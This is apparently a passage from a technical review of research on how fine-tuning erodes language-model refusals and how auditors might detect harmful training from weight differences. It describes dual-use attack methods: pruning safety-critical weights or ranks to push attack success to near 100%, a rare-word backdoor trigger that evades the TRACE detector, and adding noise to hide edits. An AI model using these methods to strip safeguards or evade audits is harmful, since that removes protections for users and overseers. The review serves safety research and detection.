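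However, the change in sharpness may be a result of lost refusals, not their cause. In a toy model with one weight θ and a refusal probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient of ln p is 1 − p, so the estimated Fisher value is (1 − p)². If p falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the value rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, because refusals became less likely. The same effect could account for some of the flattening after safety training, which makes refusals more likely. It doesn't obviously explain why the increase was concentrated in the last layers, so the location of the change is better evidence than its size.

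Guo and colleagues also copied hidden states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's state at the first answer token restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal words and compliance words. But a model computes its next-token probabilities from that state with only a normalization and one matrix multiplication. Copying it would restore almost any lost behavior at that token, so the result is little evidence of where the problem began.

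A more useful measurement converted the hidden state after every layer into next-token scores. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and went higher. This suggests some of the tendency to refuse remained after fine-tuning.

A few safety examples were also enough to restore refusals. Ten brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held up, but Guo and colleagues don't report whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests.

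They also found that starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered ASR without further training. ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for a Llama-3.1 model trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for one trained with 10,000. They take this as evidence that the models kept their safety-relevant representations. But refusal openings had much the same effect on the pretrained models that Qi and colleagues tested, which had no safety training.

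The routing explanation predicts that freezing the late feed-forward matrices during benign fine-tuning would protect refusals, and it would be wrong if refusals disappeared just as fast. Guo and colleagues call for methods that protect the route but don't test one.

### Learning rate, batch size and the amount of training

A harmless dataset might weaken refusals because the training is too aggressive, whatever the examples contain. Guo and colleagues cite *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) for this view, and their results partly support it. The 100 Alpaca examples that broke Llama-3.1's refusals under full-weight training did no damage with LoRA.

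ASAM is a training method that looks for weights where small changes don't raise the loss much. After 100 examples, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) compared with ordinary training, from 75.4% to 63.3% for Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% for Qwen. After 5,000 examples the benefit was mostly gone. ASR was 68.5% with ASAM and 71.2% with ordinary training for Llama, and 60.3% and 57.9% for Qwen.

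Learning rate and batch size also affect how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. When Guan et al. raised the learning rate above 0.00005, harmfulness rose and then leveled off, and it was highest with batches of 10 to 20. He et al. trained on the maths problems most similar to harmful data and found much less damage with batches of 50 than with batches of 10 or 20. Larger batches also mean fewer updates, which may account for part of the difference.

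The strong version of this explanation, that content hardly matters, is wrong for Llama-2, because Alpaca examples from opposite ends of the two-sided ranking had very different effects under the same settings. Content mattered less for Llama-3.1, where even the examples least similar to harmful data broke refusals. The weaker claim, that aggressive settings are necessary, would be wrong if gentle training also broke refusals. LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples weakened Llama-3.1's refusals, which is some evidence against this claim.

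### Unusual examples

Guan and colleagues start from the idea that safety training keeps a model within a familiar range of behavior, and that unusual examples shift its weights in ways that take it out of that range, even when their text is harmless. They cite as evidence the damage that examples with large gradients do to safety.

Much of that damage may come from short answers, which dominated the selection before the researchers corrected for length. In a separate test, they trained the model on random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens. The model became very harmful, at least on the one category of harmful requests they tested, and also less useful. They explain this with shallow alignment, since a three-token answer trains only the opening of a response. Their corrected score favored longer answers and still found damaging examples, so short answers can't be the whole explanation.

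Guo and colleagues used the same selection method on Alpaca but trained on the examples it ranked lowest. If only unusual examples did damage, these should have been nearly harmless.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct version | ASR, lowest-ranked 100 | ASR, random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 70.6% | 63.4% |

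The lowest-ranked examples broke refusals in all three versions, and in the last version they did more damage than random examples. Unusual examples may increase the damage, but they aren't necessary for it. The averages come from only two random seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Which explanations predict a trace specific to harm

If aggressive training settings weaken refusals, the trace should grow with the learning rate and the number of steps, whatever the data. If unusual examples weaken them, unfamiliar legal or medical data could leave the same trace as an attack. A detector based on either trace would flag many legitimate customers.

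After benign training, Guo and colleagues measured the change in the last layers that the routing explanation predicts, but they didn't run the Fisher analysis on a model trained on harmful data. Their results can't show whether harmful training sharpens the same matrices more, so for now the change is at best a sign of lost refusals.

The shallow explanation predicts that harmful fine-tuning changes how a model begins its answers to harmful requests, and list-format examples from Alpaca should cause the same change. Later tokens may not help distinguish harmful from benign fine-tuning either. If safety training barely changed the model's predictions for those tokens, harmful fine-tuning has little to undo there.

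Shallow alignment suggests a sharper difference between harmful and benign data before training. When the base model would refuse a request, it gives a high probability to an opening such as "I cannot", while the harmful training answer begins by complying. For an ordinary request, the base model gives a refusal little probability, even if the training answer begins in an unexpected way, such as with a numbered list. A provider could therefore measure the probability of a refusal on each training request and flag those where it is high but the training answer complies. This uses the base model as a content filter, so it would miss the "obedient agent" set, whose requests are all harmless.

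## Safety-critical weights and the safety basin

The simplest way to compare a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model's is to see where they differ. Researchers have found small parts of the weights that refusals depend on, but checking whether fine-tuning changed these parts doesn't seem to be a reliable way to tell whether it was harmful. Refusals can fail even when these parts are unchanged, and harmful updates don't seem to change them more than benign updates do.

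### Weights that matter for refusals and little else

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that Llama-2 chat models need for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. Refusing also takes general ability, because a model that turns down a request for five steps to commit fraud has to understand the request, recognize fraud and write a coherent reply. Many weights that matter for refusals therefore matter for ordinary tasks too.

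They scored each weight W by how much the loss on a set of answers would change if someone set that weight to zero:

$$I(W) = \text{average over examples of } \left|\,W \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}\,\right|$$

This is again the first-order Taylor approximation, since zeroing a weight changes it by its own value. They computed the score on 420 harmful requests that the model had refused, and again on ordinary Alpaca examples. Safety-critical weights are those in the top q% for refusals but not in the top p% for ordinary answers.

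Suppose weight A has a value of 0.5, with a slope of 0.06 on refusals and 0.002 on ordinary answers. Its scores are 0.03 and 0.001. Weight B has a value of 0.8 and slopes of 0.05 and 0.04, so its scores are 0.04 and 0.032. B matters more for refusals than A does, but it also matters for ordinary answers, so only A is safety-critical.

They ran a similar search over directions instead of single weights. A layer with 4,096 outputs has up to 4,096 independent output directions, which the paper calls ranks. For each layer, they found the directions that carry most of the output on refusals and on ordinary answers, and removed

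$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi_u)\,\Pi_s\,W$$

Here Π_s keeps the part of the output in the main refusal directions, and (I − Π_u) then discards anything in the main directions for ordinary answers. If the main refusal direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the main ordinary direction is (1, 0), only (0, 0.6) is left to remove.

Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100%. Removing fewer than 100 ranks, about 2.5% of the total, also raised it sharply. In one setting that targeted six refusal directions and protected 96 ordinary ones, ASR was 71% on plain harmful requests and 97% with an adversarial suffix, while average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed at 0.58.

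Removing the top-scoring refusal weights without protecting the ordinary ones also destroyed refusals, but accuracy fell to about 0.35. That is no better than guessing, which would score about 0.38 because three of the six tests offer two options and three offer four. The 3% result is also a little less impressive when compared with guessing. Wei and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above 0.5, but a drop from 0.58 to 0.5 would lose about 40% of the model's margin over guessing.

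The outputs of more than half of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, could separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the most accurate heads raised ASR less than removing the safety-critical weights did, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. A part of the model can therefore carry information about harm without being the part that refusals depend on, so the search has to test what each weight does.

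### Freezing the safety-critical weights

If refusals failed only because fine-tuning changed these weights, keeping them fixed should protect the model. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the highest-scoring refusal weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and training the rest on Alpaca examples. This was benign fine-tuning, although they call it an attack. The table gives ASR after training.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
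|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 50 or more examples, freezing weights made almost no difference until two-thirds of them were frozen, and even then ASR was at least 85%. He and colleagues measured only 13.0% for the same model after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. Wei and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which probably explains part of the gap, and the training settings may explain some of the rest.

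Wei and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis from another group's work, that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. They didn't look for these pathways inside the fine-tuned models. As an illustration, suppose a model refuses whenever a score is above 2.5, and safety-critical weights contribute 2.0 to it while the other weights contribute 1.0. If training can't change the safety-critical weights but lowers the other contribution to 0.2, the score falls to 2.2 and the model complies.

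Other freezing experiments have produced conflicting results. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, cite Poppi and colleagues, who froze safety-related weights and still lost refusals, and Li, Yao and colleagues, who preserved refusals by freezing whole "safety layers". Freezing complete layers leaves fine-tuning far fewer ways to remove refusals than freezing scattered weights does, which could explain the difference.

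The freezing test shows that fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing without changing its safety-critical weights, so a detector can't conclude that a model still refuses just because these weights haven't changed. The test doesn't show whether harmful fine-tuning changes them more than benign fine-tuning does when they aren't frozen.

### The safety basin

Another approach asks how far the weights can move, in any direction, before refusals fail. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, describe the procedure. It starts from the aligned weights θ and picks two random directions, scaled to length 1. The next step is to move the weights by a distance α along one direction and β along the other, and measure the ASR:

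$$f(\alpha, \beta) = S(\theta + \alpha\,\hat d_1 + \beta\,\hat d_2)$$

S is the safety measure, usually ASR, so lower values are safer. When S is plotted over α and β, the surface is low and flat around the original weights, then rises abruptly. The safety basin is this flat region, where S stays below a chosen threshold.

In an invented example with one direction, ASR might be 1% at distances of 0 and 0.1, 2% at 0.2, 3% at 0.3 and 85% at 0.4. With a threshold of 10%, the model is still inside the basin at 0.3 and outside it at 0.4. The distance to the edge of the basin measures how much random change the model tolerates, so a model with a wide basin is harder to damage by accident.

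Ponkshe and colleagues, summarizing work by Peng and colleagues, note that fine-tuning, however, moves weights out of the basin, while random changes inside it leave safety intact. The size of a weight difference is therefore not enough to tell whether the change is safe, because its direction also matters.

The basin is not much use for detection by itself. Finding its edge requires changing the weights and measuring refusals many times, and anyone who can do that can measure refusals in the fine-tuned model directly. The basin also describes only an update's effect, so it cannot distinguish a model that lost its refusals after training on Alpaca from one that lost them after training on harmful answers.

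### The alignment direction in AsFT

Yang and colleagues asked whether the basin is equally wide in all directions. They computed an alignment direction by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version:

$$d_{\text{aligned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}$$

For Llama 2, this is the chat model minus the pretrained model that it came from. Both are public, so anyone can compute it.

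They measured how far three models could move along this direction, and along one obtained by harmful fine-tuning, before safety fell below a threshold.

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the result a "narrow safety basin", long in the alignment direction and thin in the harmful one. Some of this is true by construction, because the harmful direction comes from training that makes harmful answers more likely, so a short step that way should break refusals. The table has no row for a benign fine-tuning direction, so it can't show whether models are especially fragile in harmful directions or in fine-tuning directions generally.

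They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and compared each weight change with the alignment direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, so they concluded that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction.

The comparison is hard to interpret. Almost any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and two independent random directions over 7 billion weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001 in absolute value. The reported random cosines are hundreds of times larger and almost identical in all six runs, between 0.00848 and 0.00849. Yang and colleagues don't explain why.

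The paper also derives a benign direction by training on benign data, but doesn't give its cosine with the alignment direction, which is the number that matters most for detection. If training on Alpaca also moves the weights almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, as one would expect in high dimensions, a small cosine doesn't distinguish harmful data from benign data.

Their defense, AsFT, adds a penalty to the training loss for the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. In fine-tuning on 1,000 news-classification examples with 0% to 20% harmful data mixed in, it lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% with ordinary training to 4.1%, and accuracy rose from 83.3% to 83.8%. On GSM8K maths problems, unsafe answers fell from 56.0% to 14.4% and accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0%.

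AsFT clearly helps, but it may not work for the stated reason. With a cosine of 0.00063, only about 0.00004% (0.00063²) of an update's squared length lies along the alignment direction. By that measure, penalizing the perpendicular part penalizes nearly the whole update, so AsFT might mainly work by keeping the weights close to where they started. Yang and colleagues ran a control that penalized movement along the alignment direction instead, and unsafe answers stayed common. But that penalty restricts almost nothing, so the result fits either explanation. A control that penalized the total size of the update would distinguish between them.

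A variant for models without a public unaligned version provides better evidence that direction matters. It uses harmful examples to find a harmful direction, then steers training toward directions perpendicular to it. Averaged over five dataset sizes, the share of unsafe answers fell from 14.8% to 9.0% with this variant, compared with 3.2% with the main method.

### Energy inside the supposed safety subspace

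Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether harmful updates change a model's weights in different directions from useful ones. They used five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the pretrained weights from the aligned ones, then used a singular value decomposition to split the difference into independent directions, ordered from largest to smallest. The k largest directions form the candidate safety subspace.

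They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 maths examples and, separately, on 4,000 harmful ones. For each weight change Δ, they computed the energy-kept ratio

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta) = \frac{\|P_k\,\Delta\|_F^2}{\|\Delta\|_F^2}$$

P_k projects the update onto the candidate subspace, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio is the share of the update's squared size that lies inside the subspace. For example, if the subspace is the first axis of a two-weight model, the update (3, 4) has a squared size of 25, of which 9 lies inside, so the ratio is 0.36.

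The ratio rose linearly with the size of the subspace and was about the same for harmful and maths training. It was also about the same in two control subspaces, one made of randomly chosen alignment directions and one made from a random matrix. If refusals had their own location, harmful updates should have had a higher ratio than maths updates, or at least a higher ratio in the alignment directions than in arbitrary ones. A detector that measured how much of an update fell inside the supposed safety subspace would have almost no signal for telling the two kinds of training apart.

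The alignment directions did differ in how much effect they had. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, added it back to the aligned model and tested the result. The table compares the top quarter of alignment directions with a random quarter as a control. The harm score is GPT-4o-mini's average rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths accuracy, before → full update | Top quarter / random quarter | Harm score, before → full update | Top quarter / random quarter |
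|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions make any update more effective, whether it teaches maths or harmful answers. The results for the two smallest models fit that well. In the other three, the top directions clearly increased harm but changed maths accuracy by only 0.01 compared with the random quarter. The maths gains in those models are small, so the difference may be noise, but the evidence that the directions are neutral is weaker there.

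### Removing harm from a mixed update

Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then tried to remove the harmful part by deleting the top alignment directions from the update. As they deleted more directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Deleting alignment directions reduced maths accuracy more than deleting random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

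The reverse operation gives similar results. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, mixed training raised maths accuracy from 0.47 to 0.60 and the harm score from 1.55 to 2.16. Keeping only the top quarter of alignment directions gave an accuracy of 0.53 and a harm score of 1.65, and keeping a random quarter gave 0.52 and 1.62.

AsFT reduced harm on maths data without losing accuracy, which seems to conflict with these results, but the methods intervene at different times. Ponkshe and colleagues split an update into parts after training, while AsFT restricts the weights during training, so the model can still learn the task in any way the penalty allows. AsFT's success therefore doesn't show that a finished update has a harmful part in a recognizable place.

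To check for a safety subspace elsewhere, they compared the dominant directions of whole updates. Their overlap score is 0 when two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when they span the same space. If harmful training mainly undid alignment, the harmful update should overlap most with the alignment update, but it didn't in any layer of any of the five models. For the aligned models, the harmful and maths updates overlapped most with each other.

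A shared training method may explain some of that, as with Wang and colleagues' danger direction. The harmful and maths runs both used short supervised training, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer process.

### What the energy test can't detect

The energy-kept ratio squares every number, so it ignores sign. In the two-weight example, the updates (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have a ratio of 0.36, although the first moves further in the alignment direction and the second moves the opposite way. If harmful and benign updates differed only in which way they moved within the same subspace, the test would not detect the difference.

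The same limitation affects Ponkshe and colleagues' test of hidden states. They ran maths prompts and two sets of harmful prompts through the models and found that the harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. But two groups can fill the same subspace and still be easy to separate. The points (−3, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 1) span the same plane as (−3, −1), (0, −1) and (3, −1), yet the sign of the second number separates the two groups. This is how attention heads could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions so accurately in Wei and colleagues' work.

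Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction in one model's hidden states can control that model's refusals. They reject the stronger claim that safety has its own stable subspace, which someone could protect or edit without affecting other abilities. Their evidence supports this for large linear subspaces in models of up to 7 billion weights, but they didn't test nonlinear structure or individual weights.

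### A small set of weights for harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked at individual weights and found much more separation. They searched for the weights that models use to write harmful answers, rather than those they use to refuse.

The method is close to Wei and colleagues', but it keeps the sign of weight × slope when scoring weights on harmful answers. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.06 scores −0.03, so setting it to zero would raise the loss on harmful answers by about 0.03. That weight helps produce harmful answers, so it is a candidate for removal unless it also matters for ordinary Alpaca answers. The harmful answers came from a version of each model with its refusals disabled.

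Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers. The edited models returned to refusing even when an attacker supplied the opening of a harmful answer. When the researchers disabled refusals too, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model didn't have this effect. General ability mostly held up, though instruction-following dropped and the models refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

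These weights seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Removing weights identified using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while those for malware and trivia questions had almost no overlap. The separation was clearer in aligned models than in pretrained ones, and it grew during alignment training across a series of OLMo-3-7B checkpoints.

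Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Dolly and tested them on harmful requests without any further attack. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how specific and useful the harmful answers were, so they aren't attack success rates. Each score is an average of three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Unpruned | Pruned before fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
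| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 (0.040) | 0.036 (0.008) | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 (0.016) | 0.083 (0.032) | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 (0.026) | 0.153 (0.042) | 32% |

The protection shrank as the models got larger, and for the largest model the gap was only about twice the spread between runs. Size may not be the cause, because the smallest model comes from a different family and the researchers chose the number of weights to remove separately for each model. They also found that harmful and ordinary abilities became easier to separate at larger scales, which would lead one to expect more protection in larger models. They caution against reading much into differences between models.

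Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, by contrast, restored most of the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, although some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. Plausibly, benign training weakens the refusals that hold back an existing ability, while harmful training can rebuild the ability itself. This difference between harmful and benign fine-tuning concerns their effects on a specially edited model, and pruning settings that worked poorly would make it harder to see. Pruned Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.153 after training on Dolly.

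### Why location falls short

The existence of harmful-answer weights is compatible with the results from Ponkshe and colleagues. Removing a weight tests whether a behavior depends on it, while the energy-kept ratio measures where training makes its changes. Training can change a behavior without changing every weight the behavior depends on. A set of only 0.001% of the weights would also barely affect a measurement over thousands of directions. Even if harmful training changed those weights ten times as much as the others, they would account for only about 0.1% of the update's squared size.

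A detector could measure the change in the harmful-answer weights separately from the rest. To test this, one could find those weights in a base model, fine-tune copies of the model on harmful and benign data with the same settings, and compare how much of each update falls on those weights. The pruning experiments measured behavior rather than weight changes, so they don't give an AUROC for such a detector.

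Another obstacle is that the important weights may not be unique. Orgad and colleagues also removed refusals from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both Wei and colleagues' method and their own, which removed about 2,600 times fewer weights. The models behaved similarly afterward, but the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02%. The difference in size explains some of the low overlap, but the result also means that which weights count as safety-critical depends on the method used to find them. A detector that monitors one set could miss damage done through another.

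Orgad and colleagues found a small third set of weights that contributed to emergent misalignment across training data on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. Removing the harmful-answer weights didn't reduce emergent misalignment, so a detector that monitored only those weights could miss training data that causes it.

The location of weight changes should be more useful when someone has edited the weights directly. Setting 3% of the weights to zero would leave millions of exact zeros that the base model doesn't have, and removing a few ranks would change the weights along only a few directions. Gradient descent rarely produces exact zeros, so the zeros would be strong evidence of editing, though ordinary pruning for compression would leave them too. An attacker could hide them by adding small random numbers to all the weights, which the safety basin suggests a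 model can tolerate.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the set of weights an update changes is at best weak evidence about its training data. The direction of the change, including its sign, may be more informative, and some detectors compare an update's direction with those of reference updates from known harmful and benign runs.

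## Reading the fine-tuning objective from weight differences

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for an auditor who has a fine-tuned model and its base but not the training data. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on target answers.) TRACE compares the direction of the suspect model's weight difference with the directions that known harmful and benign training produce in the same base model. The auditor never has to run the suspect model, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the right test prompts.

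### From reference models to a score

The auditor first fine-tunes copies of the base model on three kinds of data. Some copies learn to comply with harmful requests from the public datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. Others learn to refuse harmful requests from the same datasets, using one of eight fixed replies. The rest train on ordinary chat, school maths and short programming problems. Each run uses 64 examples and 100 training steps, with LoRA on the attention query and value matrices. Bao and colleagues trained 16 copies of each kind, though four to eight did nearly as well.

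The auditor then subtracts the base weights from each copy and averages the differences within each kind. This gives three prototypes: μ_C for harmful compliance, μ_S for refusal and μ_B for benign training. TRACE only needs to tell harmful training from everything else, so it merges the last two into one non-harmful prototype:

$$\mu_N = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_S + \mu_B)$$

Next, it approximates the suspect model's weight difference by a sum of these two prototypes, γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N. It chooses the non-negative coefficients γ_C and γ_N that bring this sum closest to the weight difference.

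The score is the harmful coefficient's part of the total:

$$s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with μ_C = (4, 1) and μ_N = (1, 3), and a suspect model's weights have changed by (1.4, 2.0). This equals 0.2 × (4, 1) + 0.6 × (1, 3), so γ_C is 0.2, γ_N is 0.6 and the score is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. In a real model no mixture matches exactly, so TRACE takes the one with the smallest squared error. It doesn't allow negative coefficients, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. For a change of (0, 3), the best unrestricted fit would use −0.27 of the harmful prototype, μ_C. TRACE instead sets γ_C to 0, refits γ_N at 0.9, and gives a score of 0.

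A score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful, because the score depends on the lengths of the prototypes and on the base model. If the non-harmful prototype were twice as long, (2, 6), the same suspect model would have a γ_N of 0.3 and a score of 0.40. Between training with no harmful examples and training with only harmful ones, the average score rose from 0.10 to 0.85 for Qwen3 with 14 billion weights and from 0.15 to 0.92 for the version with 32 billion. If the score rose linearly in between, 0.25 would correspond to a contamination rate of about 20% in the smaller model and 13% in the larger one. Bao and colleagues call the score a "geometric coordinate rather than a direct estimator".

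### Does the score follow harmful training?

Bao and colleagues mixed harmful and benign examples at 19 contamination rates from 0% to 100%. They trained ten models at each rate for each of four base models, 760 in all. They compared the scores with the contamination rates using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives this correlation and three others.

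| Base model | Score and contamination rate | Same, for full-weight training scored with LoRA references | Score and ASR | Score and ASR, with objective and training stage held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.988 | 0.967 | 0.931 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.986 | 0.916 | 0.716 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.987 | 0.916 | 0.887 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.854 | 0.30 |

The ordering in the first column is almost perfect, although the method does worse at contamination rates of 1% or 2%. But a dataset with more harmful answers also has more harmful requests, so the score might only reflect the topic. To test this, the researchers trained pairs of models with the same requests, benign examples, order, random seed and settings. In each pair, one model learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC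 of 0.988.

This control is good but imperfect, because the refusing models learned the same eight refusal texts as the refusal references. Memorizing a few short texts could change the weights differently from learning many varied answers, whether or not the texts are refusals. Variety can't fully explain the scores, because the benign models also learned varied answers and scored low. A stricter control would use refusals written separately for each request.

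The amount of training doesn't explain the result either. Bao and colleagues saved 300 models at five stages between 10 and 200 steps. The weight difference grew under all three kinds of training, but the score stayed clearly higher for harmful training. In six of the eight benign and refusal settings, the score stayed flat or fell. When they statistically controlled for average request and answer length, the correlations with contamination rate stayed above 0.95.

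### Transfer to other data and to full-weight training

An auditor usually won't have the dataset that an attacker used. Bao and colleagues therefore built the references from one of two harmful datasets and scored models trained on the other. The scores' correlation with contamination rate ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. The test had only four contamination rates, and the five models at each rate are tied, which caps the correlation at 0.97 even when the order is perfect. Six of the eight combinations reached that cap. The lowest correlation, 0.79, was for Llama with references from BeaverTails and test models from PKU-SafeRLHF.

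They also wrote a new dataset that shared no requests with the references, and the correlations were between 0.983 and 0.990. In both tests the score separated complying from refusing models almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.9997. These AUROCs somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the refusing models in the "unseen" test still learned the eight fixed refusals, and both tests started at a contamination rate of 5%, above the range where TRACE has trouble.

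References trained with LoRA could also rank models whose weights had all changed, as the table shows. This is surprising because in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the direction that separates harmful from non-harmful training with LoRA had a cosine similarity of only 0.003 to 0.006 with the corresponding direction from full-weight training. Still, the similarity is larger than chance would typically produce. Llama's query and value matrices hold about 670 million numbers, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00004. A small shared component may be enough to rank models. In OLMo the cosine was 0.951, and Bao and colleagues don't explain why it is so different.

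TRACE may succeed where the search for a linear safety subspace failed because TRACE keeps the sign of each change, which the energy-kept ratio ignored. It also compares each update with examples of harmful and benign training, so it can detect a harmful signal that is small and spread across the model. Auditing an evenly spaced quarter of the layers still gave correlations of 0.968 to 0.987.

### The score and the model's behavior

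To test whether high TRACE scores go with unsafe behavior, Bao and colleagues ran four automated jailbreaks on the 300 models and measured ASR. The correlations between score and ASR were 0.72 to 0.93, mostly because models trained to comply have high scores and ASRs, while models trained to refuse have low ones. With the training objective and training stage held constant, the correlations fell to between −0.18 and 0.52. TRACE is thus much better at identifying which kind of training a model had than at measuring how much that training weakened its refusals.

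Backdoors are harder for TRACE to detect. The researchers trained models on a dataset that pairs a rare word, SolidGoldMagikarp, with toxic answers. With half the examples poisoned, the models gave toxic answers to nearly every request that contained the word and to at most 0.5% of the others. TRACE usually rated backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.232. When a quarter or more of the training examples were poisoned, the AUROC was 0.

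Adding a prototype made from 24 backdoored references raised the AUROC to 0.721, ranging from 0.56 for OLMo to 0.99 for Qwen. With eight references, the AUROC was only about 0.35. These references used the same trigger and dataset as the test models, which is more than an auditor would usually know. The test had at most five clean models per base model, so the AUROCs are coarse. The extra prototype also lowered the AUROC on harmful training with no trigger, from 0.911 to 0.875 on data like that of the references and from 1.000 to 0.954 on the new dataset.

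### What TRACE leaves open

Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning or training in several stages, both of which are common in commercial models. The largest model had 32 billion weights, and both models above 8 billion were from the Qwen3 family. The work is a preprint, and its code is in an anonymised repository.

An auditor would also need a threshold. Changing the learning rate, number of steps or LoRA settings shifted the scores but barely changed their order, so a threshold that suits one training recipe may flag too many or too few models trained with another. The paper reports AUROCs but no false positive rate at a fixed threshold. The references must start from the same base model as the suspect, so each new base model needs its own set.

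### Thirty-eight adapters and their singular values

TRACE needs examples of harmful training on each base model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried summary statistics of the weight difference instead, though a classifier that uses them still needs labelled adapters. He made 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and fixed his hypotheses in advance.

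| Adapters | Number | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | supervised training on preferred answers |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | preference training with the labels swapped, on conversations about harmlessness |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | the same, on conversations about helpfulness |
| Steered | 10 | no training; he wrote a direction from the model's hidden states into the adapter |
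| Left over from a pilot | 4 | preference training |

The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two answers to the same request and trains the model to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Swapping the labels trains the model to make the worse answer relatively more probable instead.

Paul's statistics come from a singular value decomposition of each update, where every direction has a size called its singular value. One group of statistics measures how large the update is. Another measures its shape, for example with the stable rank:

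$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

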